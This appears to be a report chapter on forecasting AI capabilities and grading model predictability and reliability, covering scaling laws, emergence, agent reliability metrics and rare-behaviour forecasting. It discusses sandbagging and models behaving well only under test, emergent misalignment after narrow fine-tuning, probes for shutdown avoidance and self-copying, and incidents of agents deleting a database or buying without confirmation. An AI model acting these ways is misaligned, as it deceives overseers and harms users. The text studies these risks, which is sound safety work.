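A coding agent that always plants a security hole would get an excellent grade for predictability. This is a strong objection to adding or averaging the predictability and severity grades, but a separate severity limit would still block the agent. Even then, buyers might read "highly predictable" as "safe", so the two grades should always appear together.

Developers might also improve a model's grade by making its behaviour more consistent but no better. Hägele and colleagues found that combining several answers from a model reduces the inconsistent share of its error. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question wrongly 60% of the time. If software runs it 101 times and returns the majority answer, the result will be much more consistent, but it will be wrong about 98% of the time.

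Grading models by the inconsistent share of their error could give a better model a worse grade, because that share can rise while total error falls, as Hägele and colleagues show. Suppose a new version of a model cuts consistent error from 0.4 to 0.1 and leaves inconsistent error at 0.1. Total error falls from 0.5 to 0.2, but the inconsistent share rises from 20% to 50%.

It would be safer to grade forecasts of what the model does, including its failures, on tasks the developer did not choose. Uniform behaviour would then get a good grade only if testers could say in advance what it would be. A sandbagging model could still get a good grade, because forecasts that were accurate throughout the assessment could fail as soon as customers started using the model.

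## How well developers predict what a newly trained model will do

Before a training run, the one forecast that developers usually get right is the model's *training loss*, which measures how badly it predicts the next fragment of text. The loss falls along a smooth curve, called a *scaling law*, as developers increase computing power, data and model size. They can fit the curve to small, cheap models and extend it to an expensive one.

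*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli et al., 2022) argued that developers could predict a model's loss and still be surprised by its specific skills. The loss does not show, for example, whether a model can write a working computer virus.

### Jumps in skill and jumps in scoring

In the same year, Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", skills that seem absent from smaller models and appear abruptly in larger ones. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) recounts that many people took this as evidence that nobody could forecast capabilities.

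Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of the jumps were a "mirage" created by the scoring. Suppose a test asks for a ten-digit answer and gives credit only if every digit is right. If a model gets each digit right with probability $p$, independently of the others, its chance of getting credit is $p^{10}$:

| Chance of getting each digit right | 50% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
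| Chance of getting credit | 0.1% | 3% | 11% | 35% | 60% | 90% |

When a test counts only fully correct answers, a series of models whose accuracy per digit rose steadily from 50% to 70% would seem to have made no progress, and the next few models would seem to improve suddenly. A developer who counted correct digits would have predicted the improvement.

The scoring does not explain every case. According to *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025), Schaeffer and colleagues themselves found that about 8% of the data sets with the sharpest jumps in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tests, stayed emergent.

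For dangerous skills, an all-or-nothing score may be the right measure. A recipe for a nerve agent with one wrong step may not work, so the danger can jump even if the underlying skill improves smoothly. That smooth improvement helps with forecasting only if somebody measured the partial skill in earlier models.

### Eighteen tests out of 46

How often does a specific skill follow a curve that a developer could extend? Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, went back to an earlier study's results on 46 common language tests. In the best case, a model's score $y$ follows

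$$y = a\,e^{cx} + b$$

where $x$ measures how badly the model predicts text it did not train on, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are numbers that researchers fit to small models. Only 18 of the 46 tests, or 39%, fitted this pattern closely. On the other 28, scores fell as models improved, rose and fell, jumped, varied too much or showed no trend.

The pattern on a single test could also change with the details of the experiment. One group of researchers found that scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, rose and fell as models improved, while another found a clean curve. The groups had formatted the questions differently and offered different numbers of answer choices. When Lourie and colleagues calculated $x$ from computer code instead of ordinary web pages, the ranking of two training data sets on a reading test reversed.

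The 39% is the share of curves that looked smooth once all the results were in. It doesn't measure how often real forecasts succeed, because a developer can fit a smooth curve and still extend it wrongly. On the other hand, some of the irregular results come from weak experiments. One set of models showed no trend on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, because the models were too similar to one another. A trend did appear across a wider range of models. Lourie and colleagues also allow that better methods may make such forecasts routine.

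Developers' forecasts are more accurate when they keep most things the same between models. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that loss corresponds closely to capability when the training data stay fixed, even if the model's size and design change. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reports that test scores often follow simple laws under controlled conditions but frequently depart from them in realistic ones. One reason is *post-training*, the further training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant. It can bring out abilities the model already had, so two models trained with similar amounts of computing power may get very different scores. A company that changes both its data and its post-training between models can therefore rely much less on these laws.

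### Two hundred copies of one model

The same training recipe can produce different results. Training starts from random parameter values and uses the training data in a random order, and the *training seed* determines both. Most studies of scaling include only one model at each size, so they cannot separate the effect of size from the effect of the seed.

Zhao and colleagues trained 200 copies of a small language model at each of several sizes to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the copies fell into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that could not, with few in between. As the models got larger, the share of successful copies rose gradually, but the typical copy went suddenly from failure to success.

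A gradual change can look like a jump when a developer trains only one model at each size. Suppose 20% of models trained at one size learn a skill, and 80% of those trained at the next size do. The developer then has a 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% chance of finding the skill only in the larger model. There is a 16% chance that both models have it, a 16% chance that neither does, and a 4% chance that only the smaller one does.

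Some sudden changes were real. Copies with a single layer failed to add the longer numbers, however wide that layer was. When the researchers kept the width fixed and added layers, highly successful copies appeared abruptly at three layers. But most copies succeeded only at much larger sizes, so a developer who trained one model at each size could easily have overestimated the minimum number of layers needed.

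The same two groups appeared in a real language model. Zhao and colleagues took a small version of Qwen, scrambled its last layers in 80 different ways, and retrained each copy on a mixture of news and multiple-choice exam questions. When exam questions made up 5% of the mixture, most copies scored close to zero because they had not learned to answer in the required format. At 10%, some copies had learned the format and others had not. Above 20%, all 80 had. A version three times as large learned the format reliably at 10%.

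The two groups remained when the researchers replaced right-or-wrong scoring with a continuous measure, so the split was not an artifact of the scoring. But the training losses of the 80 copies formed a single smooth hump, so a developer could have predicted the loss well without knowing which group a copy would join.

These were small models, and training a frontier model 80 times would cost far too much. Larger models learned more reliably, so seeds may matter little for skills that a frontier model learns easily. They probably matter most for skills that a model is only just able to learn, and a dangerous skill that no earlier model had is likely to be one of these.

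### Signs before the skill appears

Developers may be able to get a warning during training. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) followed small models with 14 million to 410 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), using ten random seeds for each size. Some skills appeared abruptly and at random times, when a model learned which earlier words to look at. A developer who knew which of these attention patterns a skill depended on could watch for that pattern.

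Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, forecast the emergence of *induction*, the ability to continue a sequence by copying what followed the same item earlier. Induction depends on a simpler mechanism that looks back one word. In 30 small models that differed only in their random seeds, the time when this mechanism formed predicted almost perfectly the order in which the models learned induction (rank correlation 0.977). The mechanism typically formed 975 training steps before induction, about 15% of the run. The training loss predicted the order equally well, but only 50 steps ahead.

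Howe also forecast a window of 300 steps for each of 15 models held back from the analysis. The windows should have been right 90% of the time, and they were right all 15 times. This is encouraging but not as precise as it sounds, since windows that were right only 82% of the time would still have a

$$0.82^{15} \approx 5\%$$

chance of a perfect record.

In a three-month training run, a warning of 15% would give developers about two weeks, enough time to prepare tests and tighten security if the method worked for frontier models. But Howe limits the result to small models and to named skills with a known precursor. Nobody has identified such a precursor for designing a pathogen or breaking into a company's network, and these skills probably combine many simpler ones.

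Before training a model, developers can at best estimate roughly how likely it is to have a particular dangerous skill, and the research offers no reliable error margin for that estimate. Testing the finished model is much more informative, but OpenAI underestimated the model that broke into Hugging Face even though it already existed.

### Forecasting the average

Average performance across many tests is easier to predict than performance on a single test because individual variations partly cancel out. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024), which supplied the 46 tests, offered a law only for average performance and left individual tests to future work.

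The research group Epoch AI maintains the best-known average for frontier models, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 on it, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since then. The best score among non-reasoning models had been rising by about 6 points a year.

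Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the 13 reasoning models that set a record between September 2024 and June 2026, and calculated a range that should contain the next record 90% of the time. It fitted a separate line to the older kind of model. Here is how three models compare with these lines:

| Model | Line | Forecast | 90% range | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (December 2024) | Older models | 134 | 129–139 | 143 |
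| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | Reasoning models | 162 | 159–167 | 162 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | Reasoning models | 168 | 164–174 | 174 |

Only the forecast for Fable 5.2 is a real test of the reasoning line, because Fable 5 was one of the models used to fit the line. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November, *The Epoch Brief*, put Fable 5.2 at 174. This is 6 points above the line, or about five months of progress at the old rate, and at the very edge of the range. If the range was correct, a score this high had about a one-in-20 chance. It could reflect faster progress, but it could also be partly luck or measurement error, since the scores are uncertain by several points. The estimate for Fable 5, for example, runs from 159 to 166.

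The reasoning model o1 was a worse surprise. It scored about 8 points above the trend line for older models, which is more than a year of progress at their rate. Extending that older line to November 2026 would have given a best score of about 146, which is 28 points too low. A trend line doesn't account for new training methods, so the 90% range is reliable only while existing methods keep improving at a similar rate.

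An on-trend average can also hide a large change in one skill. In *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026), the benchmark company Mercor reported that Fable 5 scored 65.5% on its software engineering test, while Claude Opus 4.8, released less than two weeks earlier, scored 45.3%. That was the largest jump between consecutive frontier models that Mercor had recorded on the test, yet Fable 5 was almost exactly on Epoch AI's trend line. A high average also doesn't guarantee useful work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong reports that Epoch AI gave these two models, the top two on its index, some of its own staff's tasks, and neither met the standard it expects of an employee.

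### Is progress speeding up?

METR had better access than most outside forecasters. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and studying data on unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised if the true figure were close to 1.3 or 3. Two years' worth of progress at the old rate would take about 18 months at the lower figure and eight months at the higher one.

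The main calculation used Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index and gave a speed-up of 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave between 1.1 and 2.9. Including models from every developer lowered the estimate to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's two possible explanations for the lower figure are that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

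Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with research, and is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain it. If so, the rate of progress now depends partly on how good the latest models are, and a straight-line forecast is likely to be too low. But outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

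Even when measuring the present, METR could not narrow the answer to within a factor of two. Disagreement can persist even about a particular model. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

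Developers can forecast average capability reasonably well about six months ahead. The error is roughly five points on Epoch AI's index, which equals four or five months of progress at the recent rate. Forecasts for two years ahead deserve little confidence, because the last change of method made the older trend useless within months.

### When narrow training changes everything else

Developers also have to predict what a model will tend to do, and they have no scaling law to extend for this. *Fine-tuning* is extra training that adapts a finished model to a particular job. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code, and it began to behave badly on subjects unrelated to programming. They called this *emergent misalignment*. It was already known that fine-tuning can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, but a model with emergent misalignment may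 give harmful answers to ordinary questions.

Fine-tuning can greatly change how a model behaves. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers in a general test from zero to about 41%.

The effect is far from universal. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the original result in GPT-4o in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), then tested 12 open-weight models from four families, scoring more than a million answers. Only two of the 12 became misaligned consistently across seeds. That is 17%, but a sample this small is compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 48%, even if the models were representative. Larger models were also more susceptible, so the low rate is not very reassuring for frontier models.

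Misalignment usually appeared late in fine-tuning, after the model had almost finished learning the intended task, so a developer could sometimes avoid it by stopping early. In a similar experiment with medical data, stopping early kept the model from becoming untruthful on other subjects in 67% of cases.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes that stopping training early removed the misalignment in one of Schreiber and Goldstein's models but only suppressed it in another. The same paper cites research by Dubiński and colleagues in which three countermeasures suitable for commercial use reduced misalignment. Some of what remained appeared only in response to particular triggers, including harmless requests. A developer who did not test those requests could wrongly conclude that the model was fixed.

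Researchers have had some success in predicting where emergent misalignment will appear. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's internal activity as it read test questions before fine-tuning. They used these recordings to predict how well aligned its answers to different questions would be after fine-tuning. This could help a developer choose what to test, but only once someone suspects that the fine-tuning data might cause trouble.

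The kind of misbehaviour that will follow is also hard to predict. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites earlier research which found that models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while models trained on bad advice tend to recommend harmful things directly. Two models with the same overall rate of misalignment could therefore need different severity grades. As of November 2026, researchers still disagreed about why such narrow training has such broad effects. Their rival explanations are hard to compare because they had tested them on different models and data.

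Dispositions are therefore the hardest of these properties to forecast. A developer can recognise some risky training data in advance, but no one has a tested method for predicting how often a new frontier model will misbehave, or in what way. Fine-tuning costs much less than training a model from scratch, so a developer can do trial runs first. If a data set causes misalignment with 30% of random seeds, the chance that it appears in none of three trial runs is $0.7^3 \approx 34\%$, and the chance that it appears in none of ten is $0.7^{10} \approx 3\%$. Even with ten runs, the developer would find only the kinds of misbehaviour it had thought to test for.

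## How much a finished model's behaviour varies

A developer can give a finished model the same task many times and count how often the result changes. On short questions, the best models of late 2026 hardly vary from one run to the next. Agents working on longer tasks vary more, though the most detailed measurements of them cover somewhat older models.

### Easy questions, sixteen times

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions like "How many coffee mugs in this picture have no steam rising from them?" The questions come in 136 families of four. Questions in the same family test the same skill and differ only in details such as names, order or layout. Each model answered every question six times, without tools.

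The usual score is the share of single answers that are right. Kelly and colleagues, who work at Google, added a much stricter one, the chance that a model gives four right answers to each of the four questions in a family, or 16 in all. If $c$ of a model's six answers to a question are right, the chance that four of them picked at random are all right is

$$\binom{c}{4} \Big/ \binom{6}{4}$$

A question's score is 1 if all six answers are right, 1/3 if five are, and 1/15 if four are. The family's score is the product of its four question scores, so one wrong answer out of 24 lowers it from 100% to 33%.

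The five best models got 96% to 98% of single answers right, but averaged only 86% on the strict score. These are the results for five of the 18 models:

| Model | Single answers | Four out of four on one question | All 16 in a family | All 16, if every answer had the same independent chance of being wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% | 59% |
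| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% | 23% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 60.9% | 25.6% | 1% |

The real strict scores are far above those in the last column, which means that wrong answers cluster on particular questions. This is clearest for GPT-6.2 Astra, whose score barely drops when it has to be right four times out of four. If it got a question wrong once, it nearly always got it wrong every time. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall on the strict score came from questions that a model always failed, and the other half came from inconsistent answers.

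A failure that repeats can still be hard to foresee. Among the 12 best models, in 61% to 85% of the families of nearly identical questions with any wrong answer, the model got only one question wrong and answered the other three correctly every time. A tester who knew that a model failed one question would have learned little about how it would do on the rest of the family. For GPT-6.2 Astra, sensitivity to small changes is therefore a bigger problem on these questions than run-to-run variance.

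Other models' mistakes are a better guide to which questions a model will fail, and human intuition is a poor one. In one family of four spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, while the other three caused hardly any trouble. Across 19 skills, models tended to do worse at the ones people found easier (rank correlation −0.64). People did worst at logical deduction, which models almost always get right, and did well at counting objects and reading text in pictures, where models are weak.

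Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed while they were writing the test, so the 86% does not estimate how reliable these models are on easy questions in general. The people they tested answered the original question in each family correctly 90.8% of the time. Each person answered each question only once, so there is no human figure to compare with the strict score.

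Consistency also depends on how long a model reasons before it answers, which users can often set. Changing the setting from low to high raised Gemini 4 Carbon's strict score from 63% to 81%. The gain was 42 points on mathematical and rule-following questions but only 3 points on vision. Anyone grading predictability would therefore have to state the reasoning setting as well as the model.

### The same job, five times

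An agent that books flights or searches the web takes many steps, and two runs of the same task can diverge at any of them. Rabanser and colleagues tested agents on two sets of tasks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, file handling and reasoning in several steps. In τ-bench, the agent acts as an airline's customer service representative and can issue refunds or change bookings. The researchers used 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because the other 24 contained errors.

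The first version of Rabanser and colleagues' study, from February 2026, covered 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The final version, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICML later that year, covered 15.

Each agent did every task five times, at temperature zero where that setting was available. The researchers then reworded the instructions in five ways, made tools fail 20% of the time, and changed the format of the data. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. Another language model checked the records for broken rules.

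The results go into twelve metrics in four groups, all on a scale from 0 to 1. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a website that the researchers keep up to date, lists these ranges for its 15 agents:

| Group | What it measures | Lowest and highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs end the same way, take the same steps and cost the same | 0.69–0.84 |
| Predictability | How close the agent's stated confidence is to what happened | 0.43–0.84 |
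| Robustness | How much accuracy survives failed tools, new formats and reworded instructions | 0.84–0.99 |
| Safety | How rarely the agent breaks rules, and how mildly | 0.77–1.00 |

The overall reliability score is the average of the first three groups. It runs from 0.69 to 0.87, while the agents' accuracy runs from 17% to 80%.

The study's main conclusion is that two years of large gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. The newest models on the tracker (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7) are all noticeably more accurate than earlier models, but on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 are no more reliable than their predecessors. Agents built on GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, which the tracker does not yet cover, may behave differently.

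Comparing the two rates of progress is slightly biased against reliability, because its overall score has less room to rise. Twelve of the 15 agents already score above 0.9 on robustness. Predictability alone accounts for more than three quarters of the gap between the top and bottom agents. The six most accurate agents are also the six most reliable, so accuracy and reliability are correlated to some extent.

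The separate metrics are more informative than the average. Agents tend to choose the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order. Smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to solve a task. Agents cope well when a tool breaks, but some do much worse when someone rewords the request.

Recent models are better calibrated, meaning their average confidence is closer to their actual success rate. Their confidence on individual tasks is not clearly a better guide to which ones they will fail. On the tracker's measure of this, 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The most accurate agent, which succeeds 80% of the time, scores 0.54. Its owner can expect about two failures in every ten tasks, but the agent's confidence barely helps identify which ones.

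Rabanser and colleagues used a single *scaffold*, the software that connects a model to its tools, for each set of tasks, and they acknowledge that a different one could change their results. They also discovered three ways their agents could reach the answers to GAIA, such as finding copies of the test online, and blocked all three before the final version.

### When four successes in five scored zero

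The first version had a mistake in its measure of *outcome consistency*, which is whether an agent succeeds or fails at the same task every time. Princeton's *Methodology* page gives the original formula. For a task with $K$ runs and a success rate of $p$, leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, it was

$$C = 1 - \frac{s^2}{p(1-p)}$$

where $s^2$ is the sample variance, the sum of squared deviations divided by $K-1$. When every result is 1 or 0, this variance equals $\frac{K}{K-1}\,p(1-p)$. The success rate then cancels out, and any task with mixed results gets

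$$C = 1 - \frac{K}{K-1} = -\frac{1}{K-1}$$

With five runs this is −0.25, which the software replaced with 0. An agent that succeeded four times out of five therefore got the same score as one that succeeded three times.

Four readers noticed the problem, and the final version uses $(2p-1)^2$ instead:

| Successes in five runs | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
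| Corrected score | 1 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 1 |

Princeton blames the mistake on dividing by $K-1$. Dividing by $K$ would not have been enough to fix it, however, because the fraction would then equal exactly 1 and every mixed task would still get 0. The correction works because it also replaces the denominator with 0.25, the largest variance that any success rate can produce:

$$1 - \frac{p(1-p)}{0.25} = (2p-1)^2$$

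The corrected score can separate two agents that are both right 60% of the time. An agent that always succeeds at the same 60% of tasks and always fails at the rest scores 1, while an agent with a 60% chance on every task scores about 0.04 after many runs. The researchers use this to answer the objection that a separate reliability score is redundant. They agree that a perfectly accurate agent would also be perfectly consistent, but no agent they tested comes close to perfect accuracy.

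But an agent can also score well by failing every time. The least accurate agent on the tracker, at 17%, gets 0.80 for outcome consistency, while one with 50% accuracy gets 0.55, the lowest score of all. Five runs also flatter erratic agents slightly. An agent that succeeds at random half the time should get 0, but its expected score after five runs is

$$(2 \times 0.5 - 1)^2 + \frac{4 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{5} = 0.2$$

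### Why safety stays out of the average

Rabanser and colleagues calculate safety from how often an agent breaks a rule and how bad the violations are:

$$\text{safety} = 1 - P(\text{violation}) \times \text{average severity}$$

A low-severity violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1. Now compare an agent that commits a high-severity violation in 1% of tasks with one that commits a low-severity violation in 4% of them:

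$$1 - 0.01 \times 1 = 0.99 \qquad 1 - 0.04 \times 0.25 = 0.99$$

The first agent might delete a customer's records, while the second might make small, easily corrected mistakes. Under the weights, one deletion counts as no worse than four small mistakes.

The researchers leave safety out of the overall score because an average would hide rare but terrible violations. They recommend treating safety as a hard constraint, in effect a gate. This is sensible, but it solves only part of the problem, because the safety score still multiplies frequency by severity. The tracker also lists these two factors separately, and they distinguish the agents. On a scale where 1 is best, the first agent would get 0.99 for keeping the rules and 0 for mildness, and the second would get 0.96 and 0.75.

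On τ-bench, the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount, and the newest models rarely committed severe ones. But 26 tasks with five runs each make only 130 conversations. If an agent committed a severe violation 1% of the time, independently in each conversation, the chance of seeing none would be

$$0.99^{130} \approx 27\%$$

### Three failures in hindsight

Could these metrics have warned anyone about real accidents? Rabanser and colleagues matched them to three.

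- **Replit's coding assistant** deleted a production database. Grading the severity of its errors in tests could have shown that it was capable of irreversible damage, and rewording the instructions could have shown whether a ban on deletion still held.
- **OpenAI's Operator** bought groceries without asking. Checking its compliance with rules could have caught purchases without confirmation, and so could comparing its steps across runs.
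- **New York City's chatbot** for businesses gave them illegal advice. Its confidence could have turned out to be higher than its accuracy, and repeated questions could have produced different answers.

The researchers conclude that systematic testing could have identified each weakness before release. This is most convincing for Operator, because OpenAI already had a rule about confirming purchases and needed only to check whether the agent followed it. It is less certain for Replit, because a test can only reveal behaviour that it gives the agent a chance to show. An agent tested on changing airline bookings has no chance to wipe a software company's database. The researchers also did not test any of the three products, so their argument rests on hindsight.

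### Do mistakes become more random as tasks get longer?

Hägele and colleagues measured error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variance, in Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of Qwen3. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. The tasks included answering multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairing real software, and answering questions about AI safety, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected. When Sonnet 4 was asked the same question about disconnection repeatedly, it gave a different response almost every time.

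In every setting, the variance share was higher where models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, so difficulty could explain this. To check, the researchers split the answers to each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer half had a clearly higher variance share, even though the two halves were about equally accurate. An answer that is unusually long for its question is therefore a warning sign that users can see.

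Deliberately giving a model a larger reasoning budget had a much smaller and mostly opposite effect. It slightly reduced the variance share for every model except Sonnet 4. The researchers suspect that a larger budget helps a model go back and correct its mistakes. This fits Kelly and colleagues' finding that newer models answer more consistently at higher settings.

As Qwen3 models got larger, the variance share fell on easy questions but stayed the same or rose slightly on the hardest ones. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a mathematical procedure that steps towards the lowest point of a curved surface. As these models got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, meaning that they learned the right target sooner than they learned to move towards it consistently.

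Averaging several answers divides the variance by the number of answers, so averaging ten leaves a tenth of it. This is useful for exam questions but rarely for an agent, because an action such as deleting a database takes effect the first time and cannot be averaged with other attempts.

The variance share can rise as a model improves, and on a single test it always does. If a program passes the test with probability $p$, the squared bias is $(1-p)^2$ and the variance is $p(1-p)$. They add up to $1-p$, so the share is

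$$\frac{p(1-p)}{1-p} = p$$

In other words, the variance share on that test is just the pass rate.

Critics of the study objected to the word "incoherence", which the first version used without "error" in front of it. By the study's measure, a broken program that gives the same wrong answer to everything would be perfectly coherent, while an excellent model whose few mistakes are random would be highly incoherent. Critics also thought the abstract exaggerated the effect of model size, since larger models were no less coherent in most of the comparisons. Some called the result for longer tasks trivial, because harder tasks naturally produce more mistakes.

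The last objection is weaker than it looks. More mistakes do not automatically raise the variance share, since a lower pass rate on a single test reduces that share. Comparing shorter and longer answers to the same question also largely removes the effect of difficulty.

The researchers accepted some of the other criticism. They changed the term to "error-incoherence", and in the revised blog post Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between a model's intelligence and its error-incoherence as "inconsistent". One of them conceded that parts of the original post were sloppy, but defended the result for longer tasks as extremely robust.

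Hägele and colleagues expect accidents from future systems more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Critics replied that an AI hiding such a goal would behave well in tests, leaving few errors to analyse. The researchers answered that its errors would show up as bias, because it would bring about the same unwanted outcome each time. That is true only once the AI acts on the goal. The study is good evidence about how models from 2025 made mistakes on tasks with known answers, but weak evidence about a model that has a reason to behave differently in tests.

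### Behaviours too rare to see in a test

A model may do something dangerous once in 100,000 requests. A test of 30 runs, or even 1,000, will almost certainly miss it. If the behaviour doesn't appear in 1,000 runs, that supports only the claim that its rate is below about one in 330.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, learned more from the same 1,000 requests by calculating the probability that each would produce a harmful response, as well as recording whether it did. Anyone with access to the model's probabilities for each fragment of text can calculate how likely a particular sentence was, even if the model refused. One request may have had a one-in-a-billion chance of producing the sentence, and another a one-in-10,000 chance.

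The requests that come closest to succeeding matter most, and they follow a pattern. Let $Q(n)$ be the probability of a harmful response to the worst request one would expect among $n$. Jones and colleagues found that it roughly follows

$$-\log Q(n) = A\,n^{-k}$$

where $A$ and $k$ are positive numbers that they fit to the ten most dangerous requests in the test. The formula comes from *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the highest flood in a century from a few decades of records.

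In practice, multiplying the number of requests by ten always divides $-\log Q$ by the same factor. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 requests. The worst one in a typical hundred has a one-in-a-million chance of success, and the worst in the whole thousand has a one-in-10,000 chance. With logarithms to base 10, $-\log Q$ has gone from 6 to 4, so the factor is 1.5. The developer can then continue the series:

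| Number of requests | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $-\log_{10} Q$ | 6 | 4 | 2.67 | 1.78 | 1.19 |
| Chance that the worst request succeeds | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 460 | 1 in 60 | 1 in 15 |
| | Measured | Measured | Forecast | Forecast | Forecast |

Had the developer simply sent each of the 1,000 requests once, the model would almost certainly have refused them all.

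To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 requests for instructions about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from samples of up to 1,000 requests and compared them with the results from samples of up to 90,000. When they used 900 requests to forecast the result for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual result.

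Across all sample sizes, 72% of the forecasts for the worst request were that close, but the average error was a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the requests, had an average error of a factor of about 250. It was too optimistic 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. Optimistic errors are more dangerous because they may lead a developer to release a model that is not ready.

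Small chances also add up over many requests. Jones and colleagues forecast this total risk and found that it can be high even when no single request is likely to succeed.

They also tried the method on a model's own choices. They wrote 100,000 sets of instructions like those a business might use to turn a general model into, say, a sales assistant. Then they asked the model multiple-choice questions in which one answer meant gaining power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. For the instructions most likely to produce the bad answer, the forecasts were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the simpler method. A model's answers to multiple-choice questions may not match what it does when it can act.

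Most of the tests on dangerous substances measured the probability that a model would produce one fixed sentence, although it could phrase the same information in many other ways. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key word. In 75% of cases, the method correctly forecast whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time.

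This work strengthens the case for treating unpredictability as part of likelihood, because it can estimate how likely a behaviour is even if it never appeared in testing. But someone has to name the behaviour first. The forecasts also covered at most 1,000 times as many requests as the test, whereas forecasting for a service that handles a billion requests from a test of 1,000 would mean extrapolating a million times. They also assume that customers will send the same kinds of request as the testers did, which isn't true of an attacker who changes tactics after every refusal. Jones and colleagues suggest continuing the measurements after release, so that a developer could see the worst real requests getting closer to producing the behaviour and act before one does.

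## Where current general-purpose models would fall

The best public models of late 2026 answer short questions almost the same way every time but vary more on long jobs, so no single predictability grade fits every use of a model. No single severity grade fits every use either, because a model that can break into a well-defended network can do little harm if the software around it only lets it look up parcels.

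The rule below therefore grades a model in one particular job. It is only an illustration, and no regulator or developer uses it.

### A grading rule

Severity is the worst credible outcome, given the model's abilities and its access in that job. An outcome is credible if somebody can describe the steps leading to it and tests have shown that the model could carry out its part.

| Severity | Worst credible outcome |
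|---|---|
| 1 | A nuisance that somebody can quickly undo |
| 2 | Losses or distress that a company can mostly put right |
| 3 | Deaths, or lasting damage to an organisation or its customers |
| 4 | Thousands of deaths, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |

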